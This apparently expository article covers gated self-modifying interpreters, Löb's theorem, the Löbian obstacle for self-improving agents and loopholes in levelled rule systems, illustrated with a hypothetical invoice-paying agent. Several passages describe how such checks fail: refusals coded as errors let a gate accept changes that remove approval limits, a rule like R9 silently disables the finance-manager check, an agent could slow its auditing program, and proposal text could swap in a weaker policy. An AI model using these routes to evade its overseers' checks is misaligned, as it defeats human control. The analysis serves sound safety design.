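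*The Theory of Fexprs is Trivial* (Wand, 1998) proves that almost no distinct terms remain equivalent when fexprs are added to the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which everything is a function. DAY (2012), in *Is contextual equivalence of a language with quote and eval, like Scheme*, gives the exact statement: two terms are contextually equivalent if and only if they are the same up to renaming of their bound variables. Wand calls the theory trivial because this leaves nothing to prove about which programs can replace which.

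The invoice agent's rulebook would also have this problem. R1 could be reworded as "There is no invoice under 500 euros that the agent may not pay without asking", which permits the same payments. If no rule can read another rule's text, the company can make this change without affecting what the agent does. But if some rule searches the others for the words "may pay", which appear only in the original, the change could alter the agent's behaviour, so someone has to check every rule that reads R1.

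Wand's theorem assumes that any surrounding program may read the text. Equivalences still hold for code that no program can read, so a designer can preserve more of them by giving mirrors only to a few auditing programs.

### Amin's gated tower

By the 1990s, most researchers had moved from reflective towers to safer tools such as macros and typed code generation. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that towers were unmanageable only because nobody could check the changes that programs made to them. Proof checkers now work on large programs, and language models can write a change together with a proof about it. Amin's design has three parts:

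- The *substrate* is the system that changes, such as an interpreter.
- The *gate* is a check that every change must pass. It should be small and mechanical, such as a type checker or the kernel of a proof checker.
- The *proposer* submits a change with the evidence that the gate requires. It can be a person, a search program or a language model.

The idea comes from LCF, a theorem prover from the 1970s. In LCF, any program may search for a proof by any method, but only a small kernel can accept the result as a theorem. Likewise, nobody has to trust the proposer in Amin's design, because the gate checks the evidence regardless of who wrote it.

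The paper's main example is a tower modelled on Black, with a gate at each boundary between levels. Each gate has a *policy*, the criterion that a change must meet. The policy for changes proposed by a level-0 program is stored at level 1, so the program cannot overwrite it directly, and any amendment must pass the gate between levels 1 and 2.

The policy in this example is *conservative extension*, which requires the new version of a procedure to return the same result as the old version whenever the old version returns one. The proposer must supply a Lean proof of this.

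### Numbers as procedures

In Black, the level-1 variable `base-apply` holds the procedure that applies functions to their arguments. For `(+ 1 2)`, it receives the addition function and the numbers 1 and 2, and returns 3. For `(2 3 4)`, it fails because 2 is not a function.

Suppose a program wants `(2 3 4)` to mean 2 × 3 × 4. It can propose this replacement for `base-apply`:

```
multn(operator, arguments) =
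    if operator is a number:  multiply it by all the arguments
    otherwise:                original(operator, arguments)
```

To propose the change, the level-0 program runs `(em (set! base-apply multn))`. The command `em` lifts the assignment to level 1, and the gate requires a proof that `multn` is a conservative extension. The proof has two cases:

1. If the operator is not a number, `multn` passes the call to the original procedure, so the result is the same.
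2. If the operator is a number, the original procedure returns no result, so there is nothing to preserve.

The gate accepts the change. From then on, `(2 3 4)` evaluates to 24 and `(+ 1 2)` still evaluates to 3.

Now suppose the program proposes a second change, which calls the current procedure and doubles any number that it returns. `(+ 1 2)` would then give 6. It gave 3 before, so the change is not a conservative extension and no valid proof can exist. In *lean-emerald*, another of the versions published as namin, Amin ran both changes with and without the gate:

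| Tower | `(2 3 4)` | `(+ 1 2)` |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No result | 3 |
| After `multn` | 24 | 3 |
| After `multn` and doubling, without the gate | 48 | 6 |
| After `multn` and a rejected attempt at doubling | 24 | 3 |

The gate in this version accepts only procedures on an approved list, each stored with a proof that Lean has checked, rather than looking for a counterexample. If the list is empty, it rejects even `multn`. The number of useful changes that get through therefore depends on how good the proposer is at writing proofs.

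*lean-emerald* also contains proofs that `base-apply` remains a conservative extension of the original at every level, however many changes the gate accepts. If a program without side effects returned a result in the original tower, it returns the same result in the changed one.

These proofs also recover a little of what Wand's theorem rules out. The program `(λx.x) 0`, which applies a do-nothing function to 0, is written differently from `0`, but both evaluate to 0 under every gate. For *lean-green*, Amin has proved that two such expressions agree when run on their own and in three particular surrounding programs. Whether they agree in every surrounding program is still open.

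### What a conservative extension can change

The guarantee doesn't cover calls that used to fail, and failures are often safeguards. Suppose the company enforces R2 by making the payment procedure stop with an error when the agent tries to pay a 700-euro invoice without asking. A new version that pays the invoice is a conservative extension, because the old version returned no result. The gate would accept it, given a proof. If the old procedure had returned the message "ask the finance manager", the gate would reject the change. A designer who relies on this policy should therefore make every refusal return an ordinary result, not an error.

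The policy also preserves mistakes. If a bug makes the agent pay duplicate invoices, those payments count as successful calls. A correction would change their results, so the gate would reject it, as it rejected the doubling. It would also reject lowering the limit from 500 euros to 300. Fixing a bug or tightening a rule requires another policy, such as a written specification that the new version must meet.

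The main theorem in *lean-green* doesn't cover speed either. It allows the new procedure to take more steps than the old one to reach the same result, so an agent could slow its own auditing program until the program was useless without violating the theorem.

*lean-green* uses a language model, Anthropic's Claude, as the proposer. In each round, Claude is given a record of which earlier changes the gate accepted and suggests a new one, which the system tries to install. Amin proved once that any procedure of a certain form is a conservative extension, so Claude doesn't write a proof for each change, and the gate checks whether the proposal has that form. The form is that of `multn`, which does one thing if the operator is a number and otherwise calls the original procedure. It doesn't restrict what happens when the operator is a number, so a proposal could make `(2 3 4)` do anything.

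A second policy in *lean-green* checks only that the procedure begins by testing for a number. That check blocked the change that made `(+ 1 2)` evaluate to 0, but it would accept a procedure that begins with this test and then handles addition incorrectly. Amin includes the policy as a deliberately weak example, and it shows that a gate can pass a demonstration without providing the guarantee.

Amin lists several other gaps. The theorem covers only the first replacement of `base-apply`, although the gate itself can handle later ones. No proof covers the complete program that collects and installs proposals. The most serious gap is that malicious text could act before the gate examines it, because the system passes the model's text to Lean, which can execute commands while reading a file. Amin describes this part of the system as a demonstration, not a security boundary.

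Previously, a proposal could contain code that switched to a weaker policy while the system was evaluating the new value of `base-apply`, and the gate would then apply the weaker policy. The system now prevents this attack by choosing which policy the gate will apply before it evaluates any part of the proposal.

With several levels, the guarantee also depends on the policies at all of them. In *lean-grey*, Amin proves that no program at any level can break conservative extension, provided that every policy in the tower, and every policy that could replace one, is sound. The result fails without this assumption, because a policy that accepts everything admits a change that makes basic operations return 0. Someone has to prove the assumption in Lean, outside the tower.

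### Systems and gates that may not fit together

Amin leaves open how to describe a system that keeps changing, which equivalences between programs survive changes that a gate has accepted, and what logic describes levels that each reason about the one below. Amin also asks which substrates and gates are incompatible in principle, so that no proposer, however capable, could get useful changes accepted.

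Wand's theorem suggests one such pair. Suppose programs in the tower can read the text of `base-apply`, and the policy requires every program that returned a result before a change to return the same result afterwards. A program that prints the text of `base-apply` would return something different after any edit, even a harmless one, so the gate would have to reject every change. *lean-emerald* avoids this because its guarantee for whole programs covers only programs without side effects, and its small language has no command for printing the interpreter's text. If a designer wants an agent to both read and improve its own interpreter, the guarantee would have to exclude programs that read the interpreter's text.

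## Why no level can vouch for itself

In Amin's tower, someone outside has to prove that every gate's policy is sound. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem show that the top gate cannot prove its own rules reliable if it reasons in a consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic. The theorems also limit what an agent can prove about a *successor*, meaning a later version of itself or a new agent that it builds.

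### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. In this section, □φ is shorthand for the arithmetical sentence "T proves φ". Unlike the modal operator with the same symbol, this □ is a predicate that applies to φ's code number, so the diagonal lemma works for it. The *soundness schema* for T consists of all sentences □φ → φ, or "if T proves φ, then φ". This is the factivity principle from Montague's theorem, with proof in place of guarantee.

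Gödel's second theorem is that T cannot prove its own consistency unless T is inconsistent. Consistency is one instance of the soundness schema □φ → φ, because when φ is "0 = 1", the schema amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1". In 1955, Martin Löb extended the result to every instance by showing that T proves □φ → φ only if T proves φ.

The proof uses three standard facts about provability:

- (A) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
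- (B) T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- (C) T proves □φ → □□φ.

Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence M that is equivalent to "if T proves M, then φ". T can then prove each of these lines:

1. M → (□M → φ), by the choice of M.
2. □M → □(□M → φ), from line 1 by A and B.
3. □M → (□□M → □φ), from line 2 by B.
4. □M → □φ, from line 3 by C.
5. □M → φ, from line 4 and the assumption that T proves □φ → φ.
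6. M, because M is equivalent to line 5.
7. □M, from line 6 by A.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

So a theory that proves its whole soundness schema proves every sentence, including "0 = 1".

T can still check individual proofs. For any particular text p, T can prove "if p is a proof of φ in T, then φ". If p is a proof, T proves φ anyway, and if it isn't, T can verify that by computation. The difficulty arises only when an agent reasons about proofs nobody has found yet, as it must when deciding whether to build a successor.

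### An agent that acts only on proofs

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a gate much like Amin's. A *fallback policy* gives the agent a safe default action for every observation. An untrusted program, the *suggester*, can propose another action, with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. If a *verifier* finds the proof valid, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the default.

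Suppose the invoice agent asks the finance manager about every invoice by default. The suggester proposes paying a 180-euro toner invoice immediately and attaches a proof that paying is at least as good for the company as asking the manager. The agent pays if the proof is valid.

The agent either takes the default action or takes one that T proves is at least as good. So if everything T proves is true, the agent does at least as well as it would by always taking the default.

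Now suppose the suggester proposes installing a successor of the same design but with a better suggester. The successor has its own fallback policy and checks proofs in a theory T′. To approve it, the current agent needs a proof in T along these lines:

1. The expected utility of installing the successor is the average utility of what the successor will do, over the observations it might make.
2. If the successor always followed its own fallback policy, the result would be at least as good as the current default.
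3. For every observation, the successor either follows its fallback policy or takes an action that T′ proves to be at least as good.
4. If T′ proves that an action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, then it is.
5. So the successor does at least as well as its fallback policy, and installing it is at least as good as the current default.

Lines 1 and 2 are assumptions about the environment and the two fallback policies. Line 3 is provable in T from the successor's source code. Line 4 is the soundness schema for T′.

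If the successor uses the same theory, so that T′ is T, the proof works as long as T contains its own soundness schema. The diagonal lemma lets a logician write down such a theory, but by Löb's theorem it proves every statement, including that a 40,000-euro invoice payment to a stranger should be approved and that the successor's fallback policy is the worst one possible.

If T is instead ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, then T is presumably consistent, but line 4 is missing. Without it, the agent can't use this argument to approve a successor whose only change is a faster proof checker, or even an action that leaves its own code unchanged. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, now known as the *Löbian obstacle*, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

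The agent could avoid line 4 if it worked out in advance every proof the successor would accept. But then the successor could do nothing its predecessor hadn't already thought of. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, adopt Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Vingean principle*, which requires that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting its actions.

### The procrastination paradox

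Fallenstein and Soares also give an example in which an agent trusts its later self too much. The agent wants a certain button to be pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. Its default is to press. It reasons as follows:

1. If I wait now, then at the next step I will either press the button or wait again.
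2. I will wait again only if I have proved that the button will still get pressed.
3. Whatever I prove is true, so the button gets pressed in either case.
4. Waiting is therefore as good as pressing, so I may wait.

The same reasoning works at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. An invoice agent with a refund to pay and no deadline could postpone the refund forever in the same way.

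An agent that uses ZFC lacks line 3, so it cannot justify waiting and takes its default action of pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. A designer who removes the obstacle has to keep the paradox from coming back. Switching from formal logic to another method of reasoning may not be enough, since the four steps require only that the agent sufficiently trust its later conclusions.

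### Seven rewrites from T7

The simplest repair uses levels. Let T0 be ZFC, and let each T(n+1) be T(n) plus the soundness schema for T(n). As in Tarski's hierarchy, each level describes only the levels below it. All these theories are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large infinite number whose existence set theorists often assume to prove ZFC consistent.

An agent that starts with T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, because T7 contains the soundness schema that line 4 requires:

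| Version of the agent | Theory | Strongest theory it can approve for a successor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T7 | T6 |
| 2 | T6 | T5 |
| 3 to 6 | T5 to T2 | One level lower each time |
| 7 | T1 | T0 |
| 8 | T0, which is ZFC | None, by this argument |

So the agent can rewrite itself seven times. Version 8 can still act on proofs about invoices. It can also approve a successor that has no suggester and always follows its fallback policy, because line 4 is then unnecessary.

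In the button example, each wait uses up a level. Version 1 can justify waiting if version 2 will use T6, and so on, but version 8 cannot justify waiting and has to press, so the delay is at most seven steps.

An agent that starts with a stronger theory can still make only finitely many rewrites. Tω combines the axioms of T0, T1, T2 and so on. An agent with Tω can approve a successor with T1,000,000, which then has a million rewrites left. Higher ordinals allow more choice about when to fix the number of remaining rewrites, but every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends. Each successor also has a weaker theory than its predecessor. T7 proves that T6 is consistent, but T6 does not. The agent might therefore gain speed with each rewrite while losing the ability to prove some theorems.

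Fallenstein and Soares consider this solution unsatisfactory because they want agents that can improve themselves indefinitely. A company that wants to supervise its invoice agent might prefer the limit. After seven rewrites, a person would have to install a stronger theory and take responsibility for judging whether it is sound.

### A sequence with no last theory

To allow endless rewrites, we could number the theories the other way, so that each T(n) consists of Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the soundness schema for T(n+1). This definition looks circular, since every theory depends on the next. In *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, Stiennon writes up a proof that exactly one sequence of theories fits the definition.

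The theories in that sequence are inconsistent. T(1) has the same axioms as T(0) except that every index is higher by one. T(0) can therefore prove that any arithmetical sentence provable in T(0) is also provable in T(1). Since T(0) contains the soundness schema for T(1), it proves its own soundness for arithmetical sentences. By Löb's theorem, T(0) is then inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided this by attaching a condition to each instance of the schema. Their theories are consistent but have some false theorems. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, reports a version without false theorems, developed with Paul Christiano at a workshop in December 2013. Each T(n) consists of PA and one further axiom:

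> If n is not the code of a ZFC proof of a contradiction, then T(n+1) is consistent.

For any particular number, such as 5, PA can check by computation that the number is not the code of such a proof, so T(5) proves that T(6) is consistent. But PA cannot prove that the condition holds for every number, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. The argument about raising every index by one therefore no longer works.

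We can show that T(0) is consistent if ZFC is:

1. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a ZFC proof of a contradiction.
2. The condition in T(n) is then false, so T(n) proves only what PA proves. T(n−1) amounts to PA plus "PA is consistent", T(n−2) adds the consistency of that theory to PA, and so on down to T(0). ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent.
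3. So ZFC proves "If ZFC is inconsistent, then T(0) is consistent", which is equivalent to "If T(0) is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
4. If T(0) really were inconsistent, ZFC could verify this by checking the proof of the contradiction. By line 3, ZFC would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent.

The consistency of the other theories follows one by one. If T(1) were inconsistent, T(0) could prove that it was, which would contradict T(0)'s theorem that T(1) is consistent.

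Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it is enough to guarantee that one class of theorems is true. Logicians call a statement Π1 if it has the form "every number passes this check", where a program can carry out the check. If T(n+1) proved a false Π1 statement, some number would fail the check. T(n+1) would also prove that failure, by computation, so it would be inconsistent. Since T(n) proves that T(n+1) is consistent, it also proves that all of T(n+1)'s Π1 theorems are true.

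"The agent never pays more than 500 euros without asking" is a Π1 statement if a program can work out what happens each day. Fallenstein's example is the goal of not destroying the world. "Someone presses the button at some point" is not Π1, so an agent cannot use this limited trust to justify waiting. Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of expected utility can also be written as Π1 statements if later rewards count for less. Rewards after a late enough step can then add only a small, known amount, so claims about finitely many steps are enough.

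The theories become weaker as the indices rise. T(n) proves everything T(n+1) proves, and also that T(n+1) is consistent, which T(n+1) cannot prove. The losses are much smaller than those of the agent that started with T7. Logicians often measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, and Fallenstein points out that this ordinal must eventually stop falling, because no sequence of ordinals decreases forever.

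### Which endless sequences exist

In the twentieth century, Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list an endless sequence of consistent theories in which each theory proves the next one consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed that it could. But as Łełyk and Walsh (2025) state in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, PA cannot prove of any such sequence that every theory in it proves the next one consistent. This limit may seem to rule out Fallenstein's sequence.

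Fallenstein's sequence is subject to this limit. Each theory proves that the next is consistent, but PA cannot prove that every theory in the sequence does this. A designer therefore needs a stronger assumption, such as the consistency of ZFC, to know that every agent in the chain can approve its successor.

*Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) gives a short proof of the limit, using a weak theory of arithmetic called EA. Let D be the statement "Some program lists theories that extend EA, the first is consistent, and EA proves that each theory proves the next one consistent".

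1. Assume EA and D, and take a list of theories as described.
2. Remove the first theory, T(0). T(0) proves that the shorter list also fits the description, because T(0) proves T(1) consistent and can verify what EA proves about the rest.
3. So T(0) proves D. Since T(0) is consistent and extends EA, EA and D are consistent together.
4. EA and D have now proved their own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem they are inconsistent, so D is false.

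The limits become stricter if each theory has to prove more about the next one than its consistency. The following table shows whether a program can list an endless sequence of theories whose theorems of the given form are all true, and in which each theory proves this about the next:

| Form of statement | Example | Does a sequence exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Every x passes a check | The agent never overpays | Yes |
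| For every x there is a y that passes a check | Every invoice eventually gets a decision | Yes |
| There is an x such that every y passes a check | From some day on, the agent makes no duplicate payments | No |

Pakhomov and Walsh proved the results in the last two rows. The "no" applies to any chain of agents that runs without outside input, because running such a chain lists its theories. If all the theories are sound, the chain eventually reaches an agent that cannot prove its successor's theory sound for statements of the third form.

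Łełyk and Walsh ask whether sequences that no program can list would do better for statements of the third form. Their answer depends on how complex the sequence's definition is and how arithmetic represents the sequence. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that for a much larger class, statements about all sets of numbers, no endless sequence exists, whether or not a program can list it.

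Albert Visser constructed a computable infinite sequence of consistent theories in which each theory proves the soundness schema for the next, for every arithmetical statement. But these theories are not sound, because they also prove that some number passes a check when no number does. An agent in the procrastination paradox makes the same kind of mistake when it proves that someone will press the button, although nobody ever does.

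### Machines that know they are truthful

Levels can also be useful in a proof about an agent whose language has none. Consider an idealised machine that knows facts about arithmetic and about its own knowledge, and that counts as knowing everything that follows from its axioms. *Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander, 2013) describes it as well known that a truthful machine of this kind cannot know both its own truthfulness and its own code. If it knew its code, it could translate "I know φ", for a statement φ, into a claim about what a particular program lists. "Whatever I know is true" would then become a soundness schema for its own theory, and Löb's theorem would apply.

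A machine can know its own code as long as it does not also know that it is truthful. For example, a program that lists the theorems of PA can contain a complete description of itself, and PA can prove facts about how that program works, but PA cannot prove its own soundness schema.

William Reinhardt conjectured that the opposite choice is also possible: a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it is *some* program, without knowing which. Timothy Carlson proved this. Carlson's machine knows PA and the following principles about itself:

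- It knows all logical truths.
- If it knows φ → ψ and φ, then it knows ψ.
- Whatever it knows is true.
- If it knows something, it knows that it does.
- For any property that it can express, some program lists exactly the numbers that it knows to have the property.

To show that such a machine is truthful, we have to show that its axioms are true when "I know φ" means "φ follows from my axioms". This looks circular, because "Whatever I know is true" is one of those axioms.

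Levels remove the circularity. The proof replaces K with numbered operators Kα, where α is an ordinal and Kα means "I know by time α". Kαφ is true if φ follows from axioms that mention only times earlier than α. We can then prove the axioms true one level at a time, because what the machine knows at each level depends only on axioms from earlier levels.

The last step is to replace all the numbered operators with a single K. Alexander's version can do this because its levels "collapse" at ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on. Suppose φ mentions only times 0 to 3, and a proof of φ also uses axioms that mention ω + 5 and ω·2. We can replace ω + 5 with 4 and ω·2 with 5 throughout the proof. The times stay in the same order and the axioms have the same form at every time, so the result is still a proof of φ, and it now mentions only finite times. Every proof uses finitely many axioms, so there are always enough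 finite times to do this. Therefore, if φ mentions only finite times, the machine knows it by time ω·2 exactly if it already knew it by time ω.

Carlson's original proof needs a much longer series of levels, which collapse only at multiples of ε₀, and relies on difficult results about the structure of the ordinals. Alexander uses simpler methods but proves less about the machine, which no longer has to know that it knows what it knows. Its knowledge still has to be closed under inference, but it has to know this only for inferences from φ to ψ in which K is nested no more deeply in φ than in ψ. Alexander also adds an axiom schema about logical truths with particular numbers in them.

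These results matter for read access. A designer could give the invoice agent the axiom "Everything I know is true" as long as the agent doesn't know which program it is. If the agent could print its source code and learn that the code was its own, Carlson's result would no longer apply. Like Bolander's theorem about introspection, this argument concerns an agent that knows everything its axioms imply. A real agent might never find the contradiction, but its designer could no longer rely on the consistency proof.

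### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent might avoid Löb's theorem by using degrees of confidence instead of proofs. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. But self-reference can still make the agent's probabilities inconsistent. Let G be the sentence "I give G a probability below 1/2", and suppose the agent knows all its own probabilities exactly. If it gives G a probability below 1/2, it is certain that G is true, so it should give G probability 1. If it gives G a probability of 1/2 or more, it is certain that G is false, so it should give G probability 0.

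Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proposed a solution in 2013 that lets an agent know its own probabilities to any degree of precision but not exactly. If the agent gives a sentence a probability strictly between a and b, it is certain that the probability is strictly between a and b. The agent can then give G a probability of exactly 1/2 and be certain that this probability is between 0.499 and 0.501, but uncertain whether it is below 1/2. No computer could run this system in practice, and Fallenstein and Soares report that it is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems are.

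Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced *logical induction* in 2016 for reasoners with limited computing power. The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but this assumes that people know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. Logical induction requires only that a reasoner's beliefs not be easy to exploit in this way, given how much computation the bets require. Demski and colleagues note that it handles some of the self-referential reasoning an agent needs to trust itself, but does not support a suitable theory of how to act.

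Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would want to modify itself, and many such agents would. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that considers only its current situation refuses. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore want to rewrite itself so that it pays. *Updateless decision theory* (UDT) removes this motive by choosing the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

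Demski and colleagues sketch three proofs that a UDT agent never strictly prefers to modify itself:

- The first concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. The proof assumes that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Any self-modifying plan then has an equally good counterpart that behaves in the same way without self-modification. However, such an agent makes only one decision, so it has no later decisions to trust.
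- The second concerns an agent that chooses one response at a time. It also assumes that if a complete plan is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent will judge each single action in that plan at least as good as its own action. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.
- The third replaces this assumption with several narrower ones, and the agent reasons about its own decision procedure.

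For the third proof, suppose the invoice agent could fix today how it will respond to a large invoice tomorrow:

1. Fixing the response is worth exactly as much as leaving the code alone and then choosing that response tomorrow.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an action today and a response tomorrow.
3. The agent knows that it will choose tomorrow's response by maximising expected utility, and expects this to achieve the value of the best combination.
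4. So fixing the response is no better than leaving the choice open.

Line 1 fails if the environment rewards particular code, for example if the company gives a larger budget to agents with a certain version number. The proof also limits each self-modification to one response to one observation, and does not allow a modification to force further ones. Line 3 is the most demanding because the agent has to know how good its response will be, though not which response it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

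All three results leave open what an indifferent agent would do. A UDT agent might still rewrite a rule if it expected the new version to be exactly as good. The results also concern only whether an agent wants to keep its design, so they apply equally to an agent with harmful goals.

Demski and colleagues hope to extend the third result to agents with limited computing power by building on logical induction. One difficulty is that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, which makes them a poor basis for deciding what the agent would have wanted to commit to. Another is that the agent has no probability for the sentence that describes its own current beliefs. At any time, a logical inductor gives probabilities to finitely many sentences, and a sentence that lists all those probabilities is much longer than any of the sentences they belong to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed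 a modification that would supply this probability, and Demski and colleagues conjecture that it will lead to a better theorem once they add further conditions on the agent's beliefs.

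## Loopholes in a levelled design

Levels restrain an agent only if the level check catches every reference to a rule and the gate catches every change. The check can miss a sentence that refers to a rule without using any of the words it looks for. The gate can miss a change that complies with every rule in force but removes the one that mattered, or a change made without editing the rulebook.

### Provability inside one level

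The invoice agent's parser works out a sentence's level from the number on "binds", but "prove" has no number. Arithmetic can express "These rules prove the sentence with code 5,071", so the parser counts this sentence as level 0, even if sentence 5,071 is a level-2 rule. A level-0 sentence can therefore refer to a higher-level sentence or to itself. Gödel's sentence G, which is equivalent to "These rules do not prove G", refers to itself.

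G is harmless on its own. Halbach and Rossi (2024), in *Syntax, Truth, Paradox*, assume that the rules prove a sentence exactly when they prove that they prove it. It follows only that consistent rules prove neither G nor its negation. But if a designer adds the soundness schema for these same rules, the rules then prove every sentence, by Löb's theorem.

A drastic remedy is to remove the arithmetic that the coding needs. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no general multiplication, cannot describe its own proofs. An agent limited to it could still work out by repeated addition that 12 boxes at 15 euros cost 180 euros, but it could not state the general rule that a total is quantity times price. This remedy fails if the agent can also join pieces of text and substitute one into another, because Halbach and Rossi derive the diagonal lemma from axioms about text alone. An agent needs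 those operations to inspect its rules. It is usually better to keep provability and leave out the soundness schema, although the agent then cannot assert in general that whatever its rules prove is true.

A designer might also relax the levels one sentence at a time, by accepting any instance of schema T that keeps the rulebook consistent. Vann McGee proved in 1992 that this lets in almost anything. For example, the rulebook does not mention bank accounts. Let A be "The agent may open a bank account", and let C be a sentence that the diagonal lemma makes equivalent to "C binds if and only if A". Now add one instance of the schema, for C:

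1. C ↔ (C binds ↔ A), by the choice of C.
2. C binds ↔ C, the new instance.
3. C ↔ (C ↔ A), from lines 1 and 2.
4. If C holds, then by line 3 so does C ↔ A, which gives A. If C does not hold, then C ↔ A fails, and since C is false, A must be true.

The agent may therefore open a bank account. The new instance passed the consistency check because the rulebook did not rule out A, and a similar instance exists for anything else the rulebook does not rule out. Admitting instances by level instead of by consistency closes this loophole, but it also excludes many harmless instances.

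### Rules that pick out their target by a fact

Suppose someone adds a rule R9: "The longest rule in this file does not bind₁." R9 names no rule, so a parser that looks up names finds nothing to check. But R9 switches off R2, which is the longest rule in the file at 72 characters and makes the agent ask the finance manager about large invoices.

R4 has 71 characters. If an editor shortens R2 by two characters, R4 becomes the longest rule, and since binds₁ applies only to level-0 rules, R2 is in force again. If the editor instead adds a long explanation to R9, R9 becomes the longest rule and refers to itself. The level restriction then makes R9 true but useless, like the earlier sentence on line 6. The restriction prevents the paradox, but it does not stop a tidying edit from changing which rules apply.

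A rule can also refer to itself by belonging to a group that it describes. The philosopher Peter Suber, whose book *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990) studies self-reference in law, gives the example "Sentences, unlike Napoleon, are immortal", which is about itself only because it is a sentence. Similarly, the rule "Every rule in this file expires in June" applies to itself if it is in the file.

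The designer can list the rules that each description currently picks out, and repeat this after every edit. This is better than requiring every rule to name its targets, which would rule out R3, a rule the company wants to keep. R3 suspends any level-0 rule that has caused two duplicate payments, so it also picks out its targets by a fact about them. However, even a small edit means checking every description again, and the check works only for facts that a program can look up. It would not work for "the rule that the finance manager likes least".

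### Predictions in place of truth

Suppose the company has a checker that reads each report and may print "true" or "false". The agent files this as report 12:

> The checker will not print "true" for report 12.

The report contains no truth predicate. It predicts what a printer will do, so it belongs to level 0. If the checker prints "true", the report is false and the checker is wrong. If it prints "false", the report is true and the checker is also wrong. If it prints neither, the report is true and the checker has made no mistake. So a checker that never makes mistakes has to leave this true report without a verdict.

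There is no paradox yet, because the printer will either print "true" or not. But if a designer gives the agent the axiom "φ if and only if the checker prints 'true' for φ", this is schema T with "the checker prints 'true'" as the truth predicate, and report 12 becomes a liar sentence. Banning the word "checker" wouldn't help for long, since the agent could describe the same event as a light turning green or a file growing by four bytes.

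The best remedy is probably to let the checker judge only events that finished before it started. It then cannot judge report 12, but it can judge a report on its verdict about report 11. The drawback is that it also cannot judge predictions, which make up much of what a planning agent writes.

An agent's own choices are also ordinary facts. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, describes how this can lead to bad decisions. In one example, an agent wants as much money as possible and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

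1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. So is the second half, because the agent does not take the $10, and logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this from its own source code.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so the agent takes the $5.

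Every sentence here is about bills and actions, so a level check would not reject any of them. *Embedded Agency* notes that making the agent somewhat uncertain about its hardware often does not help. An agent that sometimes acts at random can learn over many similar choices what each action leads to, but the invoice agent would have to make some payments at random to do this.

### Levels without a bottom

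Yablo's paradox arises when levels go down forever. Every sentence in it refers openly and only to lower levels, so the paradox doesn't need a hidden reference.

Suppose the invoice agent can start a helper one level down, that helper can start another, and nothing limits the depth. Number the helpers 1, 2, 3 and so on from the top. Each files the report "No helper below me files a true report". The contradiction then follows as before:

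1. No report can be true. If one were, every report below it would be untrue, so the next one down would be true as well as untrue.
2. All the reports are therefore untrue, which makes each of them true.

With only three helpers there is no problem. Helper 3 has no helpers below it, so its report is true, and the other two reports are false.

Saul Kripke wondered in 1975 what would happen if Tarski's languages went down forever, each with a truth predicate for the next. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox*, Albert Visser showed in 1989, independently of Yablo, that such a hierarchy can produce paradoxes. In Visser's version, each level has its own truth predicate, so helper 1 writes "untrue₁" and helper 2 writes "untrue₂", and each predicate covers only reports from further down. Every report respects the order of levels, but the contradiction still follows.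 So even with separate truth predicates, the design still needs a lowest level. Halbach and Rossi add that Kripke later said his 1975 remark was not about this paradox.

The derivation depends on the move from line 1 to line 2. We can prove line 1 for each helper separately, but line 2 requires it for all helpers at once, and ordinary arithmetic has no rule that combines infinitely many proofs into one general conclusion. *Yablo's Paradox and ω-inconsistency* (2005) argues that if schema T holds only for each report separately, the theory is consistent. But the theory then proves that each particular report is untrue and that some report is true. An agent that reasoned with this theory could search forever for the true report.

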